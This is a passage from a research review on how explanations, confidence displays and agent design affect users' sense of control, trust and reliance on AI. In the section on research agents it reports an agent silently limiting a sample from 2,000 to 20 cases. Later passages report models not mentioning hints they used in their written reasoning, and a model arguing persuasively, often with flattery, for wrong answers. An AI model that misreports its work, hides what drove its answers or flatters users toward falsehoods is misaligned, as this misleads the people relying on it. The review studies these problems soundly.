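Binding also covers less than the word "agency" suggests. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) points out that the standard measures concern bodily movements and their effects, and so may miss control over decisions. Someone can approve a plan with the same keypress whether they spent an hour working it out with an AI or never read it, so timing the keypress is a poor way to judge whose plan it was.

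### Telling the user what the machine will do

If people feel less in control because they don't know what a system will do next, telling them should restore some of that feeling. In *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (2018), Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested this in two experiments where people supervised an aircraft and received messages announcing the system's next action. The messages improved performance and made people more willing to accept the system's actions. Pagliari and colleagues report that the messages also strengthened people's sense of control.

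Announcing the next action does not explain it, so the benefit may have come simply from knowing what to expect.

In *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), Vantrepotte and colleagues tested a different kind of information, the system's confidence. Participants had to avoid an obstacle by going left or right. They chose the direction on some trials, and the system imposed it on others. When the system displayed its confidence in the direction to take, participants had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and rated the system more favourably. But letting the system choose also went with a stronger sense of agency, which the researchers attributed to the lighter mental load. Berberian and colleagues had found the opposite effect of automation in the flight simulator.

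The follow-up, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023), compared systems that were worse than the participants, about as good, or better. On each of 432 trials, participants saw a cloud of moving dots and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. They chose freely on half the trials and had to follow the system on the other half. The system also showed its confidence in each direction on half the trials. A sound followed each keypress, and participants estimated the delay. The analysis included 34 of the 40 people recruited, leaving out six whose estimates barely tracked the real delays.

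Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 127 with the most reliable. Under the usual interpretation of intentional binding, they felt most in control with the least reliable system. This effect appeared only when the system showed its confidence (184 milliseconds with the least reliable system and 121 with the most reliable). When the system did not show its confidence, reliability made no clear difference, and binding was stronger when the system imposed the choice (156 milliseconds) than when participants chose for themselves (121).

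Vantrepotte and colleagues argue that binding reflects how much effort people put into controlling the task. In their view, people work harder alongside an unreliable system if they can tell it is unreliable, which the confidence display made possible. This would be good for calibration, since users would pay attention where it was most needed. But their account is hard to reconcile with the 2022 experiment, in which showing the system's confidence strengthened the sense of agency while participants reported investing less effort. It also conflicts with Chen and Zhang's ratings, which rose with reliability.

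Binding can increase when the machine performs worse and also when it overrules its user, so it is hard to treat as a measure of how much control users feel. It probably reflects several things, including effort and perceived cause. An argument about AI assistants should not rely on binding unless ratings or behaviour support the same conclusion.

In the same experiment, users accepted the system more as their sense of agency fell. Ratings of its usefulness rose from 45 for the least reliable version to 67 for the most reliable, while binding weakened. *Research on factors affecting trust formation of generative AI agents* (2026) also did not find the link it predicted between perceived agency and trust, and suggests that users who can step in and correct an agent may become confident in themselves rather than in the agent. Restoring users' sense of control and earning their trust are therefore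 separate tasks, and an assistant could succeed at only one.

*Aligning Minds and Machines* tested explanations that gave actual reasons, using a simulated self-driving car. Automation lowered participants' ratings of their control, and explanations partly restored them, especially when they covered both the immediate action and the wider goal. Explanations helped less when participants had said what they wanted and got a different outcome. This seems correct, since hearing a good reason for turning right does not give control back to a passenger who asked to turn left.

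### Out of the loop

The last part of the chain, the difficulty of taking over, is the out-of-the-loop problem that the puzzle researchers referred to, and it has the longest history. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system for navigation decisions and then let it fail. People with poor situation awareness, or grasp of what was happening and what it implied, took longer to decide after the failure. Leaving people more control reduced the loss of awareness. Awareness probably fell because people had moved from working on the information to passively receiving it.

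Users can become detached from the task even when they understand the machine's actions. A student who follows every line of a worked solution may still be unable to solve the next problem, and an operator who understands each automatic step may be slow to work out the next one. Explanation could keep users informed, but it is unlikely to have the same effect as doing part of the work.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared the effects of automating different parts of a task. Thirty people did a simulated control task in which the human, the computer or both could monitor displays, generate options, select one and carry it out. The computer helped most by carrying out the chosen option, as long as nothing went wrong. When the automation failed, people recovered worse if they had not been carrying out the options themselves.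 This is a problem for AI agents, because execution is much of what people want to hand over to them.

The review by Pagliari and colleagues offers some evidence that could link a weaker feeling of control to poor takeovers from a machine. People pay more attention to events that they control and remember them better. Drivers using cruise control take longer to brake in an emergency than drivers managing their own speed. But these findings come from separate experiments, and they also fit a simpler explanation, in which doing less both weakens the feeling of control and leaves people less up to date on the task, without one causing the other. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change how much control people feel while keeping their actual part in the task the same, and then make the machine fail.

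*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this history to AI agents. It starts from Bainbridge's (1983) irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less practice and awareness its operator has when the system needs help. Agents also produce plans, reasoning, tool calls and files faster than anyone can read them, and they ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Some developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

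Mitchell and colleagues argue for better design rather than report an experiment, and much of their support comes from older automation and from users' own accounts. Their point about volume is still a useful check on the demand for explanations, because a user who gets a reason for each of an agent's four hundred steps may know no more than before.

### Losing touch and pulling back

Users who no longer understand a task can make opposite mistakes. A distrustful user notices that they cannot follow the AI and stops using it or undoes its work, including correct work. A complacent user does not notice, or does not mind, and accepts incorrect work. Both would score badly on a test of what the AI had done and why, but a trust questionnaire would put them at opposite ends of the scale. A designer who knows only that a user is detached therefore cannot tell whether that user needs reassurance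 or a warning.

Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, found something close to distrustful detachment among people who use agents for research. They interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One saw an agent drop promising hypotheses for no visible reason. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. A third found that a faulty condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, and caught it only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious.

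Every participant described delegating more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they could not. One had been "bit hard" by decisions he could not see and became less willing to give agents long tasks. Another, whose agent sometimes laid out its options with reasons, followed its top recommendation about 80 per cent of the time.

Twelve heavy users described their own habits to a team that was building a tool for this problem, so their accounts can't establish how common the pattern is. It is also unclear whether pulling back was a mistake. The agents had made serious errors, and a researcher who delegates less after one may be calibrating well. The 80 per cent figure doesn't show good judgment either, because nobody recorded how often the recommendations were right. The Rush Hour players who dismissed correct moves as random are a clearer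 example of under-reliance.

Pulling back also partly reverses detachment, because people become involved again in the work they take back. But they lose the agent's help and the time it takes to understand what it has already done. Nine of the 12 said they typically needed at least an hour to make sense of a run.

### Accepting code that looks finished

Programmers in an October 2026 experiment were complacent and often accepted wrong code that looked finished. Before the experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. Some described becoming "mindless" once an assistant had proved reliable, and one scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with an agent that edited their code directly.

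In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. All the code had to pass automatic checks that participants could not read. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. A visible failure made the checks fail, with a comment pointing out the problem, while a silent defect passed them. In one billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero.

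Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had performed, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second. The number of tasks that reached each stage shows that participants were rarely idle.

| What participants did in tasks with a silent defect | Round 1 (of 36) | Round 2 (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required one | 33 | 32 |
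| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 |

Almost everyone checked something in both rounds. The improvement came from choosing better checks and understanding the results, though practice may also have contributed. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

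Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the tasks where they missed the defect. A third of all the tasks had no defect, and another third had one that the checks exposed. If participants repaired all the exposed defects, about 80 per cent of their final solutions were correct, so high confidence was reasonable on average. But their confidence hardly changed from task to task. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. In Lee and See's terms, this is a failure of resolution more than of calibration in the narrow sense.

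Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked distinguished caught defects from missed ones better than their ratings of how sure they were. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They were not typing for 62 per cent of the time when they caught the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they missed it, so they may have spent many of the pauses thinking.

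A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) when the defect came in the task right after the failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a single success may be enough to make people complacent again, but warn that the second figure comes from only six people.

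There is another reason to doubt the size of this effect. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure caught it 39 per cent of the time. If extra care wore off, detection should have returned to about that level, but it was only 9 per cent. The six people may have been unusually weak at spotting these defects, or unlucky. The 50 per cent rate is also only modestly better than 39.

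The experiment had no participants who wrote the code without an agent, so it can't show that delegating caused the misses. People also overlook faults in their own code. The tasks were short and low-stakes, and one participant said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. The defects varied widely in difficulty, with fix rates of 8 per cent for one and 75 per cent for another, so a different selection could have produced a very different overall rate.

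Participants could read the code and question the agent about it whenever they liked, so a lack of explanation is not an obvious cause either. Some asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five tasks, participants ran a test whose output exposed the defect, but they did not recognise it.

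## What an explanation does to trust and reliance

The programmers who accepted defective code could question the agent about it at any time, and some did, but they accepted the code anyway. An explanation can change what users do by letting them check the answer, by showing them where the system is weak, or merely by making the system seem competent. Only the first two help users tell good advice from bad.

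### Three routes

Suppose the Rush Hour assistant had been a weaker program that sometimes made bad moves, and had displayed a short note with each move. A note that a truck was blocking the red car's lane would have let the player check the board. A note that the program had searched only ten moves ahead would have revealed a weakness, so the player could have been more careful on long puzzles. A note that the move came from an advanced algorithm would only have made the program seem competent. Many explanations work in more than one of these ways. A list of sources lets people check an answer, but it also makes the answer look well researched to someone who never opens them.

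The difference matters for calibration. Take questions with two possible answers, and let $p$ be the share of questions on which the AI is right, $a_R$ the share of right advice that users accept and $a_W$ the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

$$\text{share of final answers that are correct}=p\,a_R+(1-p)(1-a_W)$$

Checking the advice and revealing weakness can widen the gap between $a_R$ and $a_W$, because the user learns something different when the advice is right than when it is wrong. A signal of competence looks the same in both cases, so it tends to raise both rates.

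If both rates rise by the same amount $\delta$, the share of correct answers changes by $(2p-1)\delta$. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, a rise of ten percentage points in both rates adds six points of accuracy, even though users have learned nothing about when to trust it. If it is right 30 per cent of the time, the same rise lowers accuracy by four points. An empty explanation can look useful in any experiment where the AI is right more than half the time, not only with a perfect AI like the Rush Hour solver.

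### What researchers knew by 2023

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations led people to accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They were testing designers' hope that people who could see the AI's reasons would accept its good advice and reject its bad advice, and so do better than either the person or the AI alone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that explanations can increase reliance without improving joint performance.

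One possible reason was that people weren't really reading the explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing, which makes users think before they accept advice, for example by giving their own answer first. This reduced over-reliance, but *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that such gains often come with lower usability and user satisfaction.

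Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that users weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of doing so. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than simply trusting it. A line drawn through a maze takes a moment to check, but a paragraph arguing for the left-hand path may take longer to assess than the maze takes to solve, so skipping it may be reasonable. This could explain why earlier explanations so often failed to reduce over-reliance, since many gave users more to read without making errors easier to find.

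### Reasons for wrong answers

Language models made the question more pressing because they give fluent reasons for almost everything they say. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers came alone, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both.

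The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last two columns show the results of the formula above, first for the experiment as run and then for a hypothetical AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, assuming people would respond to it in the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when AI was right (%) | Agreed when AI was wrong (%) | Correct, AI right half the time (%) | Correct, AI right 90% of the time (%) |
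|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

When answers came without an explanation, people agreed with wrong ones more often than with right ones. This was because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually the one that sounded right.

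Explanations raised people's agreement with the AI's right answers by 11.0 points and with its wrong answers by 4.6, but Kim and colleagues report that the two increases did not differ significantly. They also report that explanations significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right relative to when it was wrong, but this would happen even if people just agreed more with every answer. Only adding sources both increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of that reduction.

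The last column shows how easily a developer could miss this. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, explanations alone would produce more correct answers than sources alone. Sources alone would do better only if the AI were right less than about 75 per cent of the time.

This gives some support to the puzzle researchers' claim, since people relied more on an AI that gave reasons. But they also relied more on its mistakes, and the explanations for wrong answers seemed just as good as those for right ones. People rated the justification for right answers at 2.58 out of 7 without an explanation and 5.52 with one. For wrong answers, the ratings were 2.81 and 5.51.

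Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, gave people a better chance to catch errors. After seeing an algorithm's rating, 218 participants rated how well each of six applicants suited a job, using the applicants' CVs. For three applicants, the algorithm's rating was 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had raised or lowered the rating. For the three inaccurate ratings, the researchers also shifted the bars downwards so that the chart contradicted the CV. For example, one applicant was fluent in English and had an above-average grade, but the bars for both features were negative.

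Participants partly corrected the bad ratings, ending up 26.9 points away from them on average, compared with 14.7 points from the accurate ones. But those who saw the charts stayed closer to the bad ratings than those who did not, and they found the bad ratings no more surprising. The charts made no difference when the rating was accurate. They made people feel they understood the algorithm better, by about half a point on a five-point scale.

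The charts may have looked like independent support for the ratings, although both contained the same error. It is less clear that the charts signalled competence, because participants who saw them and those who did not rated the algorithm similarly on competence and trust. The result also needs to be replicated, because Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis after the effect they had predicted failed to appear. Their published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007, not below 0.001 as they report.

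Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to work out how explanations mislead people. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, with advice from an AI that the researchers had set to be right only half the time. About half the participants saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's verdict. Afterward, all participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome.

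People who found the AI more transparent thought it more competent and gave it more of the responsibility. Both beliefs were associated with more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Among people with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency directly helps people catch errors but also makes them less careful. They estimate a direct effect of −0.26 on these switches and an indirect effect of +0.43, for a small overall increase.

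The evidence for this is weak, although it would explain the mixed results in the field. The researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations, and the correlation between seeing them and making harmful switches was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. The other links are between ratings that people gave after finishing the task, when anyone who had followed the AI had a reason to describe it as competent. The protective effect of transparency appears only after adjusting for trust and responsibility. Transparency may itself have changed both, which is the same problem as with the puzzle ratings.

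Participants in the experiment formed their own judgment before seeing the advice, as in the mildest kind of cognitive forcing. Even so, the advice made their answers worse on balance. Across both groups, the average participant switched from right to wrong 1.0 times in twelve tasks and from wrong to right only 0.6 times.

### Pointing to evidence the user can see

If the effort of checking matters most, explanations should work best when they refer to something in front of the user. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using trivia tournaments between teams of experienced players. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. A team that always took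 a correct AI answer when either AI teammate had one would have scored 77.6 per cent.

Teams abandoned wrong answers 12 per cent more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one case, one AI agreed with the team's answer with 95 per cent confidence, while the other disagreed with 80 per cent confidence but cited the question's wording. A player said they trusted that citation more, and the team switched to the right answer.

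But quotations also persuade people who don't check them. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI's explanations and looked at which predicted that its answer was correct and which predicted that the team would choose it. Correct answers tended to come with explanations that showed coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question, while teams tended to choose answers whose explanations contained quotations and shared words with the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both, so a developer could persuade more users by adding quotations without making the answers better.

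These are correlations, and explanations that cited clues may have come from better systems or accompanied easier questions. A language model also scored the explanations for understanding, and its scores may have been higher because the answers were right. In the researchers' coding of the match videos, explanations accounted for only 4.4 per cent of the teams' revisions, compared with 54.8 per cent for agreement between the AIs.

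Links to sources are harder to use than clues in a question, because the user has to leave the answer to check them. Theta's users opened at least one link in only 22 to 28 per cent of the cases where links were available. Still, 45 of them wrote that they had rejected an answer because the sources contradicted it. Another 29 had rejected answers because they had no sources, and links made people more confident even in wrong answers. The researchers had also made sure that every link was real and relevant, which is unusually favourable because language models sometimes invent sources. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they give an answer little support.

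Making evidence easier to see does not always change behaviour. The system in *PaperTrail* (2026) matched each claim in an AI's answers about research papers with the evidence for it. The 26 people who tested it trusted the AI less with this display than without it, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly. A test this small could easily have missed a modest change. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), people compared better and worse answers from an AI that used a search system. Some ignored the explanations because they already felt sure about the topic.

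### Showing where the system is weak

Some explanations expose errors by accident. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or with none. The contradictions came from only three questions and the researchers had not planned them, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the lower reliance. But if the effect is real, a developer who removed the contradictions without correcting the answers would remove a useful warning.

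An uncertainty display is meant to reveal a tool's weaknesses, but it is only as good as the estimate behind it. In the trivia tournaments, one AI interrupted a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the AI. When teams based a decision on the confidence scores, they were right 52.3 per cent of the time.

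*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared finer and coarser displays of uncertainty. In the study, 192 people saw eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty bar for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the argument, a third saw the less certain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty display. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

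Shading individual words to show uncertainty raised agreement with the AI to 73.0 per cent, compared with 67.4 per cent in the group shown no uncertainty information. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, as one would expect if the shading made the AI seem more competent. The shading shows how likely the model was to choose each word, not how likely a statement is to be true. A model may give two synonyms similar probabilities while getting the fact wrong.

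Scores for each step did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but they reduced outside checking. People shown the scores opened links on 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent without scores, and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 34 per cent. One participant explained that the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". People shown the scores did check more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the scores may have helped them decide where to look.

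None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62 and 66 per cent in all four groups. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model was overconfident, in which case no display of its uncertainty could have shown users where it was wrong. They calculated and drew the uncertainty differently in each display, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences.

Developers can instead describe a system's limits in advance. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 members of the British public to judge 15 predictions from an AI for detecting skin cancer. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map showing which parts of the image had influenced it. Some groups first saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph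 could change the prediction considerably.

That warning made only a small and inconsistent difference to calibration. It had a significant effect on trust, compared with seeing no examples, in three of six analyses, each using a different measure of the AI's performance. A large effect was perhaps unlikely, because people could not work out from a general warning which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

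Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the briefing. The particular set of 15 cases accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the briefing for about 3 per cent. But part of the 31 per cent comes from how the researchers measured calibration, as the distance between a person's trust and the AI's performance, usually on that set. If everyone had rated their trust at 70 out of 100, people whose AI was right 70 per cent of the time would have looked perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right half the time would have looked overtrusting. When the researchers analysed the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

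Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. Participants never found out which predictions were correct, so they had little to learn from.

### Arguments against a bare hint

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied whether people received that information. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with the language model GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one for the wrong answer. In the fifth, both argued against the participant's original answer.

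In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. By the fifth question, the helpful assistant had given four true arguments and the unhelpful one four false ones, and they persuaded 95 and 61 per cent of participants respectively. In the second experiment, participants received no feedback, and the two assistants were almost equally persuasive on the fifth question, at 90 and 89 per cent.

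Participants had been unsure about these fifth questions. The third experiment, with 420 people, was a harder test because they had answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95 per cent. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Half the participants had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that gave an answer without reasons. The table shows how many participants gave up their correct answer.

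| First four pieces of advice | Conversation (%) | Bare hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All right, with feedback | 67 | 25 |
| All wrong, with feedback | 21 | 6 |
| All right, no feedback | 38 | 19 |
| All wrong, no feedback | 48 | 16 |

Overall, 42 per cent gave up a correct answer after a conversation and 17 per cent after a hint. The assistant's reasons may not account for the whole difference, because in a conversation it could also answer objections and flatter people, and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. A group that read a fixed written argument would have helped separate these effects.

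Feedback helped people distinguish a good assistant from a bad one, whether or not the assistant gave reasons. By the main measure, the assistant's record affected reliance on hints about as much as it affected reliance on conversations. People can therefore learn how far to trust an assistant that never explains itself, provided they find out whether it was right, which the Rush Hour players never did.

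The arguments did help some people. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the assistant had any record, people accepted 84 per cent of true arguments and 57 per cent of false ones that went against an answer they had felt confident about. On questions they had been unsure about, true arguments had no advantage, and Jones and colleagues found none for bare hints either. Reasons seem to help people who already know enough to judge them, and those people often don't need to ask.

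Few assistants have instructions to argue for false answers, so the persuasion rates may be higher than in ordinary use. But an ordinary assistant that makes a mistake will usually defend it just as fluently, and most users don't get an immediate correction.

### Reading a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can sometimes read it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues in which seeing a model's multistep workflow made people more critical, but also overloaded them and did not improve the team's performance.

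Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers notice flaws in such reasoning. They showed each of 800 people an image with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning for it. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They then asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error.

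People flagged 69 per cent of the reasoning chains with a contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of the sound chains, so some of the correct flags were probably guesses. People who missed a flaw gave the model an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while those who spotted one gave it 1.99.

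Confident wording led people to flag fewer chains (40.5 per cent) than neutral wording (47.0 per cent) or cautious wording (50.4 per cent). These averages appear to include the sound chains, so confident wording may simply have made people less willing to flag anything. Trust was 2.70 with both confident and neutral wording.

Missing steps are hard to notice because nothing on the page shows that they are missing. They were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six models. Some of the omissions may have been harmless steps that readers thought too obvious to mention. Moral verdicts are also harder to verify than code or arithmetic, so people may do better where they can test the result.

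Using another AI to check the reasoning only partly solves the problem. Missing steps were also the hardest flaw for the same six models to detect. When the researchers prompted the models to look specifically for missing steps, detection rose to 90 per cent, but the models also flagged half of the sound chains.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

A step missing from an explanation may be the one that most influenced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its answer. Kim and colleagues don't assume that a language model's explanations are faithful. They define an explanation as an account of why the answer is correct, which may not be why the model gave it.

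Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes too. If it doesn't, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. They can also add a hint to the question and look for cases where the model follows the hint without mentioning it. Yanda Chen and colleagues used this second test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that models did not always mention the hints they used.

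Faithfulness may not matter when someone is checking a single answer. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, and a quotation from the question is useful even if the model added it afterwards. Faithfulness does matter when people use explanations to judge where a system is weak, because they are treating the stated reasons as evidence of how it will behave in other cases.

A hiring system might favour applicants whose CVs resemble those of past employees, while its written explanations mention only grades and experience. For most applicants, both standards give the same rating. A recruiter checks twenty explanations against the CVs, finds every statement true and concludes that the system bases its ratings on grades and experience. Then an excellent applicant with an unusual career gets a low rating, and the explanation mentions a real but minor gap in experience. The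 recruiter's earlier checks don't show whether this rating is sound, because they tested whether the statements were true, not how the system produced its ratings. The explanations have not changed the system's error rate, but the recruiter now trusts it more.

Two of the experiments above deliberately used unfaithful explanations, meaning that the reasons given could not have produced the answer. Kim and colleagues chose each answer first, right or wrong, and then asked ChatGPT why it was correct. Jones and colleagues assigned GPT-4.5 an answer and told it to argue for that answer. Yet one of Theta's users complained that the answers without explanations "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion", apparently believing that the ones with explanations did.

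A faithful explanation of the hiring system would have mentioned the resemblance to past employees, and the recruiter would probably have trusted the system less, with good reason. A developer who chose between the two explanations by asking users how much they trusted the system would pick the unfaithful one. A better test would be to have users predict the system's ratings for new applicants, including some with good grades and unusual careers. Users who had read the unfaithful explanations would predict the wrong ratings for those applicants.

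## When help should arrive and who should start it

Even useful help can take time to read or break a user's concentration, so an assistant that starts by itself must weigh the chance that the user wants help against the harm done if they don't. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research set out a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), and recent work on proactive assistants still builds on it.

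### The threshold for stepping in

Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. It was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want their calendar. It could then look for a date in the message, open the calendar and fill in a draft appointment. This saved several steps if the user wanted to arrange a meeting, but otherwise put an unwanted window on their screen.

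The user either wants help or doesn't, and the system either acts or waits, so there are four possible outcomes. Let $u$ be the value of each outcome to the user and $p$ the probability that the user wants help. The system should act only if acting has the higher expected value:

$$p\,u(\text{act, wanted})+(1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})>p\,u(\text{wait, wanted})+(1-p)\,u(\text{wait, unwanted})$$

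Only the differences between outcomes matter. Let $B$ be the gain from wanted help, $u(\text{act, wanted})-u(\text{wait, wanted})$, and let $C$ be the cost of unwanted help, $u(\text{wait, unwanted})-u(\text{act, unwanted})$. The condition becomes $pB>(1-p)C$, so the system should act when $p$ is above the threshold

$$p^*=\frac{C}{C+B}$$

If wanted help has a value of 10 and unwanted help has a value of -5, stepping in is better on average than doing nothing when the chance that the user wants help is above 5/15, or one third. An assistant can therefore be right to step in even when the user probably doesn't want help, because the possible gain is twice the possible loss.

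The threshold depends on the user's situation. If the user is absorbed in another task and an interruption would do 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to two thirds. If the user is in a hurry and the same help would bring 20 units of benefit, it falls to one fifth.

The probability in this rule covers only what the user wants, so it leaves out whether the system can deliver it. LookOut could correctly infer that someone wanted an appointment and still pick the wrong day. Suppose wanted help is correct 70 per cent of the time, with a value of 10 when correct and −5 when wrong. Its average value is then 5.5, and the threshold rises from 33 to 48 per cent. Horvitz recommended doing less but doing it correctly. For example, when LookOut could not identify the day, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

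### Asking first

The system can also ask whether the user wants help. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but it delays help that the user does want. The table adds this option to the example, with made-up values relative to doing nothing.

| What the assistant does | User wants help | User does not want help |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | +10 | −5 |
| Asks first | +8 | −1 |
| Stays out | 0 | 0 |

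Asking is better than staying out when $8p>1-p$, or when the probability $p$ is above one ninth. Acting is better than asking when $10p-5(1-p)>8p-(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above two thirds. So the assistant should stay out below 11 per cent, ask between 11 and 67 per cent, and act above 67 per cent.

This middle range exists only if the penalty for an unwanted question is small. If the penalty were 4 instead of 1, both thresholds would be one third, and asking would never be the best choice. LookOut kept the penalty small by withdrawing its question if the user didn't reply. It waited longer for an answer when the user was more likely to want the service.

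Help that people want can also come too early. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before they were ready to open the calendar. They took longer with longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut based its delay on message length.

### What an AI move was worth in Rush Hour

The same reasoning applies to the Rush Hour experiment in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), which charged 5 cents for each AI move and a cent for each second. The AI took half a second to select a car and half a second to move it, so a move cost about 6 cents, or 5.5 cents when the AI moved the same car again and didn't have to reselect it.

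A player working alone paid only for time. Help was worth buying when the player would otherwise need more than about six seconds to get one step closer to the exit, which might take several moves if the player went wrong and had to go back. Having the AI solve an entire puzzle with an 18-move solution would have cost about $1.08, so anyone who expected to solve it in less than 108 seconds should have worked alone.

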